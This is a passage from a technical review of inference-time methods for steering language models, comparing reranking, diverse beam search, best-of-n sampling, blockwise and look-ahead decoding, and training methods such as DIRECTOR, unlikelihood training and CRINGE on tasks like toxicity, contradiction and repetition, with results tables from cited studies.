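| English to Tamil | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

In German-to-English translation, the reranker achieved about 40% of the possible gain. It could do little for Tamil, where the generator was weak and even the best candidates were poor.

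Human raters noticed less of a difference. They scored 750 German sentences translated by beam search and by the combined system, and Lee and colleagues counted scores within 5 points of each other on a 100-point scale as equal. The combined system was better on 149 sentences, worse on 82 and equal on the other 519.

Reranking helped more when it had more candidates to choose from. On the validation set, its advantage over beam search alone grew from 1.4 BLEU with 5 candidates to 3.4 with 200, while beam search alone stopped improving at about 10. The gain was smaller with a better generator. When Lee and colleagues trained the generator on additional machine-translated text, its score without reranking rose from 24.7 to 31.6, and the gain from reranking fell from 2.9 to 1.5.

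They also tested whether reading the whole text in both directions helps. Their reranker, which does this, scored 27.6, compared with 26.8 for one that read the translation from left to right. However, the left-to-right version started from the translation model's weights, while theirs started from a language model pretrained on text in 100 languages. Without that pretraining, their reranker also scored 26.8, so the advantage may come from the pretraining.

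Such a reranker needs a lot of data because it learns from one score per sentence instead of one per token. Without machine-translated training data, it scored only 25.6. *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking* (2022) describes a method that needs no new data and no larger model. The translation model translates its own training set, and a copy of the model learns to predict the BLEU score of each translation.

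### Lists of near-duplicates

A reranker can't return a text that beam search has already dropped. In the earlier example, a beam of two ended with one phrase containing *bruise* and one containing *hematoma*. Suppose instead that after *hematoma* the generator gives *in* a probability of 0.60 and *near* 0.35, and that after *bruise* the most likely next word is *on*, at 0.50. After the first step, the beam still holds *hematoma* (0.50) and *bruise* (0.30). After the second, the most likely phrases are "hematoma in" at 0.30, "hematoma near" at 0.175 and "bruise on" at 0.15. A beam of two keeps only the phrases with *hematoma*, so even a perfect classifier couldn't select the plainer wording.

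A beam of three would keep "bruise on" for now, but the problem returns as the text gets longer. If a report has six places where two wordings are about equally likely, it has 64 versions with similar probabilities, which could fill a beam of 50 by themselves. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that most of the finished texts tend to descend from a single highly rated partial text.

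Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*, use an example from image captioning to show how similar the top candidates can be. For a photograph of a bus, the top two captions were "A bus is stopped at a bus stop" and "A bus is parked at a bus stop". They measured variety in dialogue, using 100 prompts from films and ten replies per method. Their measure was the number of different two-word sequences in the ten replies divided by the total number of words. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply was fluent, adequate and interesting.

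| Method | Variety | Fluent | Adequate | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.45 | 95% | 62% | 34% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 0.80 | 76% | 40% | 39% |
| Iterative beam search | 0.74 | 90% | 52% | 34% |
| Diverse beam search | 0.37 | 92% | 60% | 37% |
| Human replies | – | 80% | 73% | 64% |

Sampling produced much more varied replies, but the typical reply was worse. This can still help reranking, which needs only one good candidate. *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking* (2024) compared 128 candidates from beam search with 200 samples drawn after removing very unlikely tokens. In this preliminary test, the beam search candidates had a higher average score, but the best sample scored higher than the best beam search candidate. About 178 of the 200 samples were distinct, which is still more than the 128 beam search candidates, so the test doesn't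 isolate the effect of variety.

### Making the candidates differ

Diverse beam search divides the beam into groups that take turns at each step. The first group runs ordinary beam search. Later groups pay a penalty for choosing a token that an earlier group has just chosen:

score of x = log P(x | prefix) − λ × (number of times earlier groups chose x at this step)

Suppose the hospital splits its beam of two into two groups of one. The first group takes *hematoma*, which has a log-probability of −0.69. In the second group, *hematoma* scores −0.69 − λ and *bruise* scores −1.20, so the group takes *bruise* if λ is above 0.51. The final list then has one phrase of each kind. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values of λ from 0.2 to 0.8 worked well for most tasks, while much higher values led to ungrammatical text.

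"Diverse Beam Search" compares its method with ordinary beam search on lists of 20 image captions, using SPICE to score whether a caption mentions the right objects and how they relate. The number of distinct four-word sequences, adjusted for length, rose from 5.67 with ordinary beam search to 13.44 with the new method. The SPICE score of the best caption on the list, which is the most a reranker could achieve, rose only from 27.34 to 28.09. In English-to-French translation, the adjusted number of distinct sequences rose from 3.23 to 5.54, and the best candidate's BLEU score rose from 18.44 to 18.77. Most of the added variety therefore did not improve the best candidate.

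In Ippolito and colleagues' dialogue test, diverse beam search produced slightly less varied replies than ordinary beam search. They describe its penalty as a comparison with the partial texts from the previous step, while Vijayakumar and colleagues compare groups within the same step. This difference may explain the conflicting results.

Iterative beam search, which did increase variety in that test, runs the search several times and prevents later runs from revisiting any partial text that an earlier run evaluated. This can exclude good candidates. With a beam of two, the hospital's first run would evaluate *bruise* and then drop it, so the second run would have to start from *fracture* and *break*.

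*Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) scores a set of partial texts together, using the determinant of a matrix that records how good each text is and how similar each pair is. For two equally good texts with similarity s, the determinant is proportional to 1 − s², so a pair of identical texts scores zero. In translation, the method produced more varied lists than ordinary beam search with little loss of BLEU.

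These methods encourage different wording without regard to the label. A list of *hematoma* and *contusion* is varied but has no plain option. Vijayakumar and colleagues also tried a penalty based on word meanings, which discourages synonyms. For the hospital, this penalty could discourage the plain word *bruise*, because it is a near-synonym of *hematoma*. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues still describe beam search as prone to repetitive output and mention diverse beam search as a proposed way to add variety.

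### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling replaces beam search with n independent samples, so one popular phrase can't push out the others. If a share p of the generator's texts has the label, the chance that all n samples miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For the hospital, p is 0.395, so the chance of missing is 13% with four samples and below 5% with six. For a label with p = 0.01, the chance of missing is 37% with a hundred samples, and getting it below 5% takes 299 samples.

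Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that best-of-n returns a given text, assuming that no two texts have the same score:

P_n(text) = F(text)ⁿ − F⁻(text)ⁿ

F is the chance that one sample scores no higher than this text, and F⁻ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. This text is selected only if no sample scores higher and at least one matches its score. In the hospital example, suppose each finished report gets the classifier's original score for its key word. *Bruise* scores above *hematoma* and *fracture* and below only *break*, so with four samples its probability of being selected is 0.95⁴ − 0.65⁴ = 0.64.

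| Key word | Score | One sample | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hematoma | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| bruise | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| fracture | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| break | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.99 |

With four samples, the result is close to the target distribution, in which *bruise* has probability 0.61 and *break* 0.11. With a hundred, the assistant nearly always reports a broken bone. Reranking uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference that *break* scores slightly higher than *bruise* but much higher than *hematoma*. Rejection sampling uses the size of the scores, and its output follows the target distribution regardless of how many drafts it takes.

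Many papers calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n from the generator as

log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. In the hospital example, the formula gives 0.64 for four samples, while the true divergence is 0.56. For a hundred samples, the values are 3.62 and 2.95. The formula keeps growing with n, but the true divergence can't exceed log 20, or 3.00, because *break* started with a probability of one in 20. The formula is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to write the same text twice, as with most long texts.

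Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n samples beats a single new sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the scorer. If there are no ties, each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to score highest. The limit is 80% for four samples and 99% for a hundred, so most of the improvement in win rate comes from the first few samples. Developers can avoid generating n samples for every request by fine-tuning the model on best-of-n outputs, as Beirami and colleagues mention Llama 2's developers did.

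### When more candidates make the text worse

A scorer's mistakes matter more as the list grows. Suppose the hospital's classifier is perfect except that it scores one kind of gibberish above everything else, and this gibberish makes up one in 1,000 of the generator's reports. The classifier would be right on 99.9% of randomly sampled reports. But best-of-n returns a plain report only if the samples include at least one plain report and none of this gibberish. The chance of this rises from 86% with 4 samples to a peak of 98.6% with 12, then falls to 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000.

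Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Since collecting human judgements for every setting would have been expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. The smaller models then picked the best of n answers, and the gold model scored the winners. The gold score followed the formula

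R = d × (α − β × d)

In the formula R = d(α − βd), R is the gain over the unsteered generator, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is highest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. It disappears at a divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million samples, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

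Larger reward models and more training comparisons both raised the gold score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random noise in the scores can't fully explain the decline. If a reward is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any apparent gain is real. More selection would still improve the text, but more slowly than the scores rise. Quality falls only if the scorer makes larger or more systematic errors on the texts it ranks highest, as in the gibberish example.

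Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of an ideal way of answering. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a sufficiently large n, the shortfall is at most a constant times

C × log(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

C measures how rare the ideal answers are for this generator. If the ideal is the generator's own distribution restricted to texts with the label, C is 1/p, or about 2.5 for the hospital. ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the generator's texts. Increasing n, the number of samples, shrinks the first term by making a good answer more likely to appear, but it increases the second by making a badly misjudged answer more likely too. They prove that in some cases no value of n achieves the accuracy that a better algorithm could.

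Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't always return the top candidate. It uses rejection sampling to draw from

P(text) × max(0, (reward − λ) / β)

The user sets β, and the program uses the samples to estimate the threshold λ that makes these probabilities add up to 1. It drops texts that score below the threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. For the hospital, β = 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.29 and probabilities of 0 for *hematoma*, 0.77 for *bruise*, 0.08 for *fracture* and 0.15 for *break*. Drawing more samples only brings the program's output closer to these values, whereas best-of-n would keep moving toward *break*. At the same settings, even a perfect score of 1 multiplies a text's probability by only 3.55, so a kind of gibberish found in one in 1,000 reports could make up at most about one in 280 of the outputs.

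Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator and up to 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the generator alone.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.61 | +0.87 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.10 | +5.61 |
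| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.12 | +12.03 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.12 | +12.44 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n made the answers worse than no selection, and the correction prevented this. With the two strongest, the methods performed about equally well. The comparison gives the correction an advantage, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but kept best-of-n at 8,192 samples, when fewer might have done better. Many of the differences across their three sets of tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because answers to these problems are either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal in that case.

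Giving the reranker a second score can also limit the damage. Chittepu and colleagues tested their harm penalty with best-of-n on 1,024 prompts, using separate reward models to judge the results. With no penalty, the selected answers were highly harmful. Multiplying the penalty by their calibrated value of 0.6 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the tested methods that don't change the generator's weights. Raising the multiplier to 2.0 made the answers less helpful and only slightly less harmful.

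GPT-4o-mini, however, rated the answers at all three settings similarly for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Chittepu and colleagues argue that it doesn't separate the two qualities well, since its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models. That is plausible, but its ratings would also be similar if the penalty had mainly changed features that affect reward models' scores but not other readers' judgments.

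## Scoring candidates before they are finished

Token-by-token guidance runs the classifier after every token, while reranking runs it only on finished texts. Other methods run it at intervals in between. Suppose the hospital's assistant considers 16 candidates at a time for a 200-token report. If it picks one after every token, the classifier runs 3,200 times. Picking one after every 16 tokens takes 208 runs, and picking from complete reports takes 16. Longer intervals also let the classifier read more of the report before each choice.

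### PACER

In *Am I Me or You?* (2021), Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues combined early and late scoring in a method called PACER ("Partial And Complete Efficient Re-ranking"). They wanted to stop chatbots from taking on their conversation partner's identity. In a fantasy role-playing game, for example, a model playing a guest told a thief, "I am your thief! I am here to steal from you!"

The classifier reads a conversation and a reply and predicts which character is speaking. PACER also uses it on unfinished replies, so it was trained on partial ones. It picked the right character out of 427 for 80.5% of partial replies, compared with 75.3% for a classifier trained only on complete replies. On complete replies it was slightly less accurate than that classifier, at 84.3% compared with 86.5%.

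PACER runs ordinary beam search at most positions. At a small share of positions, such as 5%, it takes the ten most probable next tokens for each partial reply and rescores each token by the classifier's probability that the partial reply plus that token is in character. When the search ends, the classifier reranks the finished replies. In the table, accuracy is the share of replies that the classifier judged to be in character, and cost is relative to beam search alone.

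| Method | Positions rescored | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | None | 88.4% | 1.0 |
| Final reranking only | None | 93.0% | 1.1 |
| Token rescoring only | 5% | 88.6% | 1.3 |
| Token rescoring only | 33% | 91.1% | 4.2 |
| Token rescoring only | 100% | 93.6% | 11.2 |
| PACER | 5% | 93.3% | 1.2 |
| PACER | 33% | 94.6% | 3.8 |
| PACER | 100% | 96.3% | 11.5 |

Rescoring tokens at 5% of positions had almost no effect by itself, so nearly all of PACER's gain at that setting came from the final reranking. Rescoring at every position added another 3 points but took almost ten times as much compute. The compute figures are only approximate, since PACER at 5% used slightly less than token rescoring alone, even though it does more work.

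The same classifier chose the replies and judged them, and Shuster and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the metric. Replies written by people scored only 92.8%, so a score of 96.3% probably reflects some fitting to the classifier's quirks. Human raters' judgments of PACER were more mixed.

### Choosing between blocks

Mudgal and colleagues also proposed a blockwise version of controlled decoding, which chooses between short stretches of text instead of single tokens. The program samples K continuations of M tokens each from the generator and keeps the one with the highest

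V(prefix, block)

where V is a learned prefix scorer that predicts the final reward. The program adds that block to the text, discards the others and repeats the process until a chosen block ends the text. If M is as long as the whole text, this is best-of-n with K samples. The blocks come from the generator's ordinary sampling, so the program doesn't need logits, only a generator that can continue a given text.

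Choosing among candidates sentence by sentence can save a lot of computation. Suppose a report has five sentences, each with an independent 0.4 chance of being plain, and the report is plain only if all five are. About 1% of complete reports qualify, so best-of-n needs 292 samples for a 95% chance of finding one. With a perfect scorer, choosing sentence by sentence needs only nine candidates per sentence for the same chance, which is as much text as nine reports. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a similar case where the reward is a sum over separate symbols, and finds that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the block. Real sentences depend on one another and real scorers make mistakes, so actual savings are smaller.

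Choosing more often also moves the text further from what the generator would normally write. Each choice adds at most as much KL divergence as best-of-n with the same number of candidates, but the program makes one choice per block:

divergence ≤ (log K − (K − 1)/K) × number of blocks

Mudgal and colleagues therefore compared methods at equal divergence. They used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the generator and fine-tuned the scorer from the same model. When the reward was the reply's length, blockwise decoding with six candidates achieved about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. The similar divergence is plausible because, by the formula, one choice among 50 adds at most 2.93 to the divergence and three choices among six add at most 2.88. Token-level guidance had a worse trade-off between reward and divergence than either method, but a better one than fine-tuning with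 DPO.

Results were weaker for rewards that are harder to predict. When a larger PaLM 2 model judged the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, token-level guidance offered little improvement over the baselines. Blockwise decoding improved the replies substantially, but it fell short of best-of-n both here and on summaries of Reddit posts. This may be because best-of-n used the full reward model, which agreed with human preferences on 71% of test pairs, while the prefix scorers agreed on only 63%, even when they scored complete replies.

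Mudgal and colleagues used an upper bound on divergence instead of the true value for blockwise decoding and best-of-n, so both methods' real advantage over token-level guidance may be larger. In their tests on reply length, blockwise decoding beat best-of-n applied to a DPO-trained model when both methods used 4, 8 or 16 candidates. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the two methods performed about the same when both were applied to a DPO-trained model with four candidates.

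Blockwise decoding can show the user text sooner than best-of-n. It can display the first block as soon as it has chosen one, while best-of-n has to finish every candidate before it can show anything.

### How long a block should be

Mudgal and colleagues found that, at equal divergence, longer blocks generally gave better results, up to 32 tokens, the longest they tested. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), whose method steers toward several rewards at once, reports that win rates in its test on conversations fell as blocks grew from 16 to 64 to 256 tokens. This appears to contradict the earlier result, but the test fixed the number of candidates instead of the divergence. With shorter blocks, the program chooses more often, so the text can reach higher rewards by drifting further from the generator.

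Blocks can also be too short. On a second set of prompts, rewards improved most with blocks of 16 or 32 tokens, and less with 4 or 8. The paper suggests that it is hard to predict how such short blocks will affect the final reward. Short blocks also vary less. If the generator gives its top token a probability of 0.99, all 16 one-token samples will be that token 85% of the time, so the scorer will have no alternatives to compare.

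Mudgal and colleagues expected blockwise decoding to process text about as fast as best-of-n with the same number of candidates. In the multi-reward test, it was much slower. With 16 candidates and blocks of 16 tokens, blockwise decoding took 3.14 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 1.0 for best-of-16 and 0.32 for the generator alone. GPT-4o rated each reply for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reply won if the lower of its two ratings beat the unsteered model's. With equal weights on both goals, blockwise decoding won only slightly more often than best-of-16, 57.6% of the time compared with 57%. The paper's own blockwise method, which gives more weight to whichever goal is doing worse, won 59.1%. The upper limit on divergence was 28.1 for blockwise decoding with equal weights, while the formula gives 1.8 for best-of-16.

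An option that needs less compute is to keep scoring single tokens but do it less often, as PACER does. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the generator's top 20 tokens at only some positions. At equal divergence, scoring every second position for summaries and every fourth for dialogue kept rewards about as high as scoring every position. Scoring every position took 2.7 times as long as scoring every fourth for summaries, and 4.4 times as long for dialogue. PACER lost more accuracy when it skipped positions, perhaps because Shuster and colleagues did not strengthen the guidance at the remaining ones.

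Blocks can be a fixed size instead of ending at natural breaks in the text. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that fixed-size blocks are sufficient with a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of an answer. The model's scores for partial and complete answers were positively correlated.

### Search over reasoning steps

Much of the recent work on this choice concerns maths problems, where a scorer, often called a verifier, checks partial solutions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, made the interval between checks an adjustable setting, g. They count in steps, which are chunks of text separated by blank lines. Each round of their search works as follows:

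1. The verifier scores all the partial solutions, and the program keeps the best B₁.
2. The generator extends each of these by g − 1 steps.
3. The generator writes B₂ alternative next steps for each one, which go back to the verifier.

With g = 1, this is beam search with a verifier's scores in place of the generator's probabilities. With g equal to the length of a solution, it becomes best-of-n. For solutions of L steps, the generator writes

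B₁ × (g − 1 + B₂) × L/g

steps in total. If the program keeps 16 partial solutions, tries four next steps for each and needs 12 steps to finish, checking after every step means writing 768 steps and scoring 768 candidates. Checking after every third step means writing 384 and scoring 256. The saving in writing comes from extending only the candidates that passed the last check.

They tested this on 500 competition-style problems, with a 7-billion-parameter generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. They chose g on a separate set of problems. The table shows the share of correct answers.

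| Method | 64 candidates | 128 candidates | 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 87.6% | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| Beam search with verifier | 87.0% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| Diverse tree search | 89.2% | 89.7% | 89.5% |
| Adjustable interval | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.4% |

The adjustable search used 51% to 59% as much computation as beam search, by the paper's formula. This saving is more impressive than the accuracy, since the search's lead over diverse tree search was fewer than five problems. The method set g using the benchmark's difficulty labels, which a new problem wouldn't have.

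Frequent checks were often redundant, since a verifier's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps more than half the time. With a large compute budget, the strongest generator did best with checks every two to four steps, while a weaker one needed a check after every step on the same problems. Using a 7-billion-parameter verifier every second step also worked better than using a smaller one at every step when the budget was large.

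*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applied blockwise search to models that write long chains of reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter scorer guided DeepSeek models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the search needed less computation than best-of-n or majority voting to reach the same performance. According to the paper, the scorer will need retraining as generators change. Mudgal and colleagues' scorer, by contrast, also worked with larger PaLM 2 models without retraining.

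### Looking ahead

Look-ahead search generates some of the text that would follow each candidate block before choosing one. If the hospital's assistant is choosing between *hematoma* and *bruise*, it can continue both versions and check whether the *hematoma* version later explains the word.

In *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (Zhang, Hong and Yu, 2025), the generator produces k possible blocks, then k continuations of each, and so on to a depth of d. Each block gets the score of its best continuation, and the program keeps the highest-scoring first block. It then searches again from there, reusing the text it has already generated. Zhang, Hong and Yu added a small scoring channel to the generator to avoid running a separate reward model.

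If the branches run in parallel, the delay grows with the depth of the search instead of the number of branches. For k = 4 and d = 3, Zhang and colleagues calculate that generating text would take three times as long as with greedy decoding. Computation grows much faster, because the program still has to write 64 new blocks for every one it keeps.

Their experiments used a smaller search, with k and d both set to 2 and blocks of ten tokens. On three sets of general instructions, look-ahead with Llama-3-8B-Instruct beat greedy decoding 79.7% of the time. Fine-tuning with DPO and then decoding greedily beat the same baseline 82.6% of the time, and combining DPO with look-ahead beat it 89.4% of the time. The judge was the reward model that had labelled the training data, so these figures are probably too favourable. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare look-ahead with best-of-n, which could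 have shown whether choosing among a few complete answers works as well.

Searching deeper improved the results, but considering more branches at each point could make them worse, a decline attributed to errors in the scorer. Chen and colleagues left look-ahead out of their search, citing earlier findings that it required a lot of computation and didn't perform best.

### Time and quality on the same prompts

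Lin and Zhang timed methods that score candidates at different points, all with the same Llama generator and a reward model, each with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the helpfulness of answers of up to 150 tokens, and MMLU-Pro measured accuracy on questions that needed longer answers. CARDS and CBS are earlier methods that score segments of text. Times are total minutes for 100 prompts.

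| Method | What it scores | Helpfulness | Minutes | MMLU-Pro | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Each token | 8.12 | 212 | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| CARDS | Segments | 8.41 | 92 | 50.3% | 528 |
| CBS | Segments | 8.39 | 327 | 51.2% | 1,860 |
| GGRO | Segments between uncertain tokens | 8.75 | 252 | 54.0% | 367 |
| Rejection sampling | Complete answers | 8.57 | 100 | 53.2% | 567 |
| Best of 64 | Complete answers | 8.67 | 201 | 52.5% | 1,293 |

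Scoring segments did not by itself beat scoring complete answers. Rejection sampling took only slightly longer than CARDS and did better on both tests, while CBS was slower than best-of-64 and did worse. GGRO, Lin and Zhang's own method, had the best scores and was the fastest on long answers, though not on short ones. When they replaced its gradient-chosen tokens with ordinary samples, which turns GGRO into best-of-n over segments, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell to 52.9%, about the same as best-of-64.

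## Direct comparisons on toxicity, contradiction, identity and repetition

Lin and Zhang's tests left out unlikelihood training. Three earlier studies from Meta's AI lab, which share two authors, together compare it with guidance and reranking, but their results conflict. Unlikelihood training clearly beat reranking at preventing toxic replies, yet it did worse than no intervention at keeping a chatbot in character. None of the generators had more than 3 billion parameters, so the scores are out of date.

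### Toxic replies and contradictions

Arora and colleagues tested how a chatbot replies to abuse. As the generator, they used BlenderBot, a dialogue model with 400 million parameters that had learned from Reddit to answer insults with insults. They prompted it with toxic comments from Wikipedia and used a safety classifier to evaluate the replies. To test for contradictions, they took prompts from DECODE, a dataset in which people had marked which replies contradicted the conversation. The reranker, FUDGE and PACER each used a separate classifier with 300 million parameters, while DIRECTOR used its own second output layer.

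| Method | Safe replies | Seconds per reply | Replies without contradiction | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.7% | 0.23 | 77.0% | 0.20 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 1.99 | 88.0% | 7.35 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 3.73 | 91.5% | 7.56 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 0.25 | 87.0% | 0.20 |
| DIRECTOR, generator frozen | 77.5% | 0.52 | 91.4% | 0.24 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 0.32 | 92.1% | 0.19 |

Arora and colleagues describe the safety judge as independently trained, but they mention in an appendix that the reranker used the same model. This overlap should have helped the reranker, which still finished well behind DIRECTOR. If the reranker went by the classifier's score alone, it always returned the reply that the judge scored as safest, so when the judge rejected that reply, it would have rejected all the others too. For about a quarter of the prompts, then, beam search probably produced no reply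 that the judge would accept.

Training DIRECTOR's classifier also changed its generator, so its lead over reranking can't be attributed to guidance alone. With the generator frozen and only the classifier layer trained, 77.5% of replies were safe, just 3 points more than with the reranker. Arora and colleagues attribute this smaller lead to a weaker classifier, since a single layer had to work with features that the generator had learned for another purpose. Training the shared core may also have made the generator itself less likely to produce hostile replies, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

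FUDGE's poor result on toxicity comes from a restricted version of the method, which scored only the generator's ten most probable tokens at each step, while Yang and Klein scored 200. If all ten tokens lead to hostile text, the classifier cannot steer the output away from it. The guidance may also have been too weak. Arora and colleagues describe FUDGE as multiplying the classifier's probabilities by the generator's, which is equivalent to a strength of 1, whereas DIRECTOR's best strength for this task was 5. On contradictions, where DIRECTOR's best strength was 1, FUDGE did about as well as the reranker. Even with ten candidates, FUDGE took 9 times as long as the baseline on toxicity and 38 times as long on contradictions, so a version with 200 would have been very slow.

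People also compared DIRECTOR's replies with the baseline's on 150 toxic prompts. They considered 107 (71%) of DIRECTOR's replies safe, compared with 54 (36%) of the baseline's. On the full test set, the classifier had accepted 90% of DIRECTOR's replies and 61% of the baseline's, so it was much more lenient than people, but the improvement was large by either measure. Nobody rated the replies from FUDGE, PACER or the reranker.

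With a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, 56.1% of replies were safe for the baseline, 59.8% for FUDGE, 66.6% for the reranker, 71.4% for PACER and 86.2% for DIRECTOR. PACER scored higher than the reranker here but slightly lower with the smaller generator, so that earlier small gap probably means little.

### Repetition

For repetition, Arora and colleagues compared DIRECTOR with unlikelihood training, using GPT-2 Medium with greedy decoding. The task needed no human labels because a program can mark every token in a repeated sequence. The overall score combines repeats of one to five tokens, including those copied from the prompt, and lower is better. The next two columns show the average number of repeats per text.

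| Method | Overall score | Single tokens | Four-token sequences | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 74.75 | 25.78 | 13.54 | 50.8 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 32.08 | 14.79 | 2.70 | 37.2 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 16.30 | 10.19 | 0.65 | 29.7 |
| DIRECTOR, trained on three-token repeats | 25.33 | 12.66 | 1.38 | 32.3 |
| DIRECTOR, trained on repeats of up to four tokens | 20.50 | 11.97 | 0.72 | 30.3 |
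| DIRECTOR, fixed length | 35.95 | 21.95 | 0.90 | 52.0 |
| GPT-2 with three-token repeats blocked | 20.99 | 16.18 | 0.11 | 44.2 |

Sequence-level unlikelihood training had the best score, and generation F1 was about the same for every method. The drawback of sequence-level training is that the model has to keep generating new text during training, while DIRECTOR learns from text that GPT-2 generated beforehand.

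Part of the improvement comes from shorter texts, which have less room for repeats. When DIRECTOR had to write 52 tokens, its score was about half of GPT-2's instead of about a third. It still avoided nearly all four-token repeats, but it repeated single tokens almost as often as GPT-2. Unlikelihood training produced the shortest texts, and Arora and colleagues didn't run this check on it, so its lead over DIRECTOR may be partly due to length.

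A simple rule that forbids repeated three-token sequences needs no training and scored about as well as DIRECTOR. But with this rule, GPT-2 often still repeated the same content in different words. In one example, its output announced a Star Wars panel at a convention centre twice, with different phrasing each time.

Text with a low repetition score can also still be wrong. Given a headline about a Canadian woman who had survived three days in a stranded car, GPT-2 copied the headline over and over, while DIRECTOR wrote a fluent news report in which the woman had died.

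### Unlikelihood training on the same tasks

Adolphs and colleagues repeated the toxicity and contradiction tests with unlikelihood training and their own CRINGE loss, which raises the probability of a likely alternative whenever it lowers that of a rejected token. They also measured toxicity with Perspective, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit.

| Method | Safe replies | Safe according to Perspective | Replies without contradiction |
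|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.4% | 77.2% | 79.3% |
| Reranker | 74.6% | – | 87.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 92.3% |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 100.0% | 94.7% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, iterated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.5% |

Unlikelihood training beat the reranker by 12 points on toxicity and 5 on contradictions. It also beat FUDGE and PACER, though its lead over PACER on contradictions was less than a point. Adolphs and colleagues copied the scores for the reranker, FUDGE and PACER from the earlier study. They retrained DIRECTOR, and its share of safe replies rose from 90.3% to 95.2%, so a retrained reranker might have improved too.

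The penalty may not account for all of the unlikelihood model's advantage. The unlikelihood model also learned to imitate the safe replies in the training data, which the reranker's generator never did. Adolphs and colleagues don't report a model trained on the safe replies alone, so their results don't show how much the penalty added.

The 99.9% for iterated CRINGE calls for similar caution because the classifier that labelled the model's new replies between rounds also scored the final results, so the model could learn its quirks. The one-round version, which didn't use those labels, scored slightly below DIRECTOR. Perspective, which was not used in training, also scored the iterated version higher than the one-round version, so the second round probably did make the replies safer. But the iterated version no longer led DIRECTOR on Perspective's scores. DIRECTOR scored 100.0% on the test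 prompts and 97.7% on the validation prompts, which suggests that differences of two points are mostly noise.

Safe replies could also be evasive. When a message expressed the hope that a group of people would die, DIRECTOR and CRINGE both answered with sympathy and a question about hobbies. CRINGE answered an obscene message by mentioning a cat. Adolphs and colleagues used generation F1 to check for bland replies, but they measured it on ordinary ConvAI2 conversations, so the scores don't show whether replies to toxic messages are evasive.

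Another, more general task used about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of a chatbot's replies as good or bad. The generator was BlenderBot 2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that uses a search engine to look up information. Averaged over about 3,500 test replies, generation F1, which measures word overlap, was 0.149 for the baseline, 0.160 for the reranker, 0.168 for DIRECTOR, 0.175 for unlikelihood training and 0.178 for both versions of CRINGE. A variant of DIRECTOR whose two output layers shared their weights matched unlikelihood training. On topics that didn't appear in training, unlikelihood training did best, at 0.185. The gaps between the trained models are too small to rank them by F1, and no one rated the models' replies.

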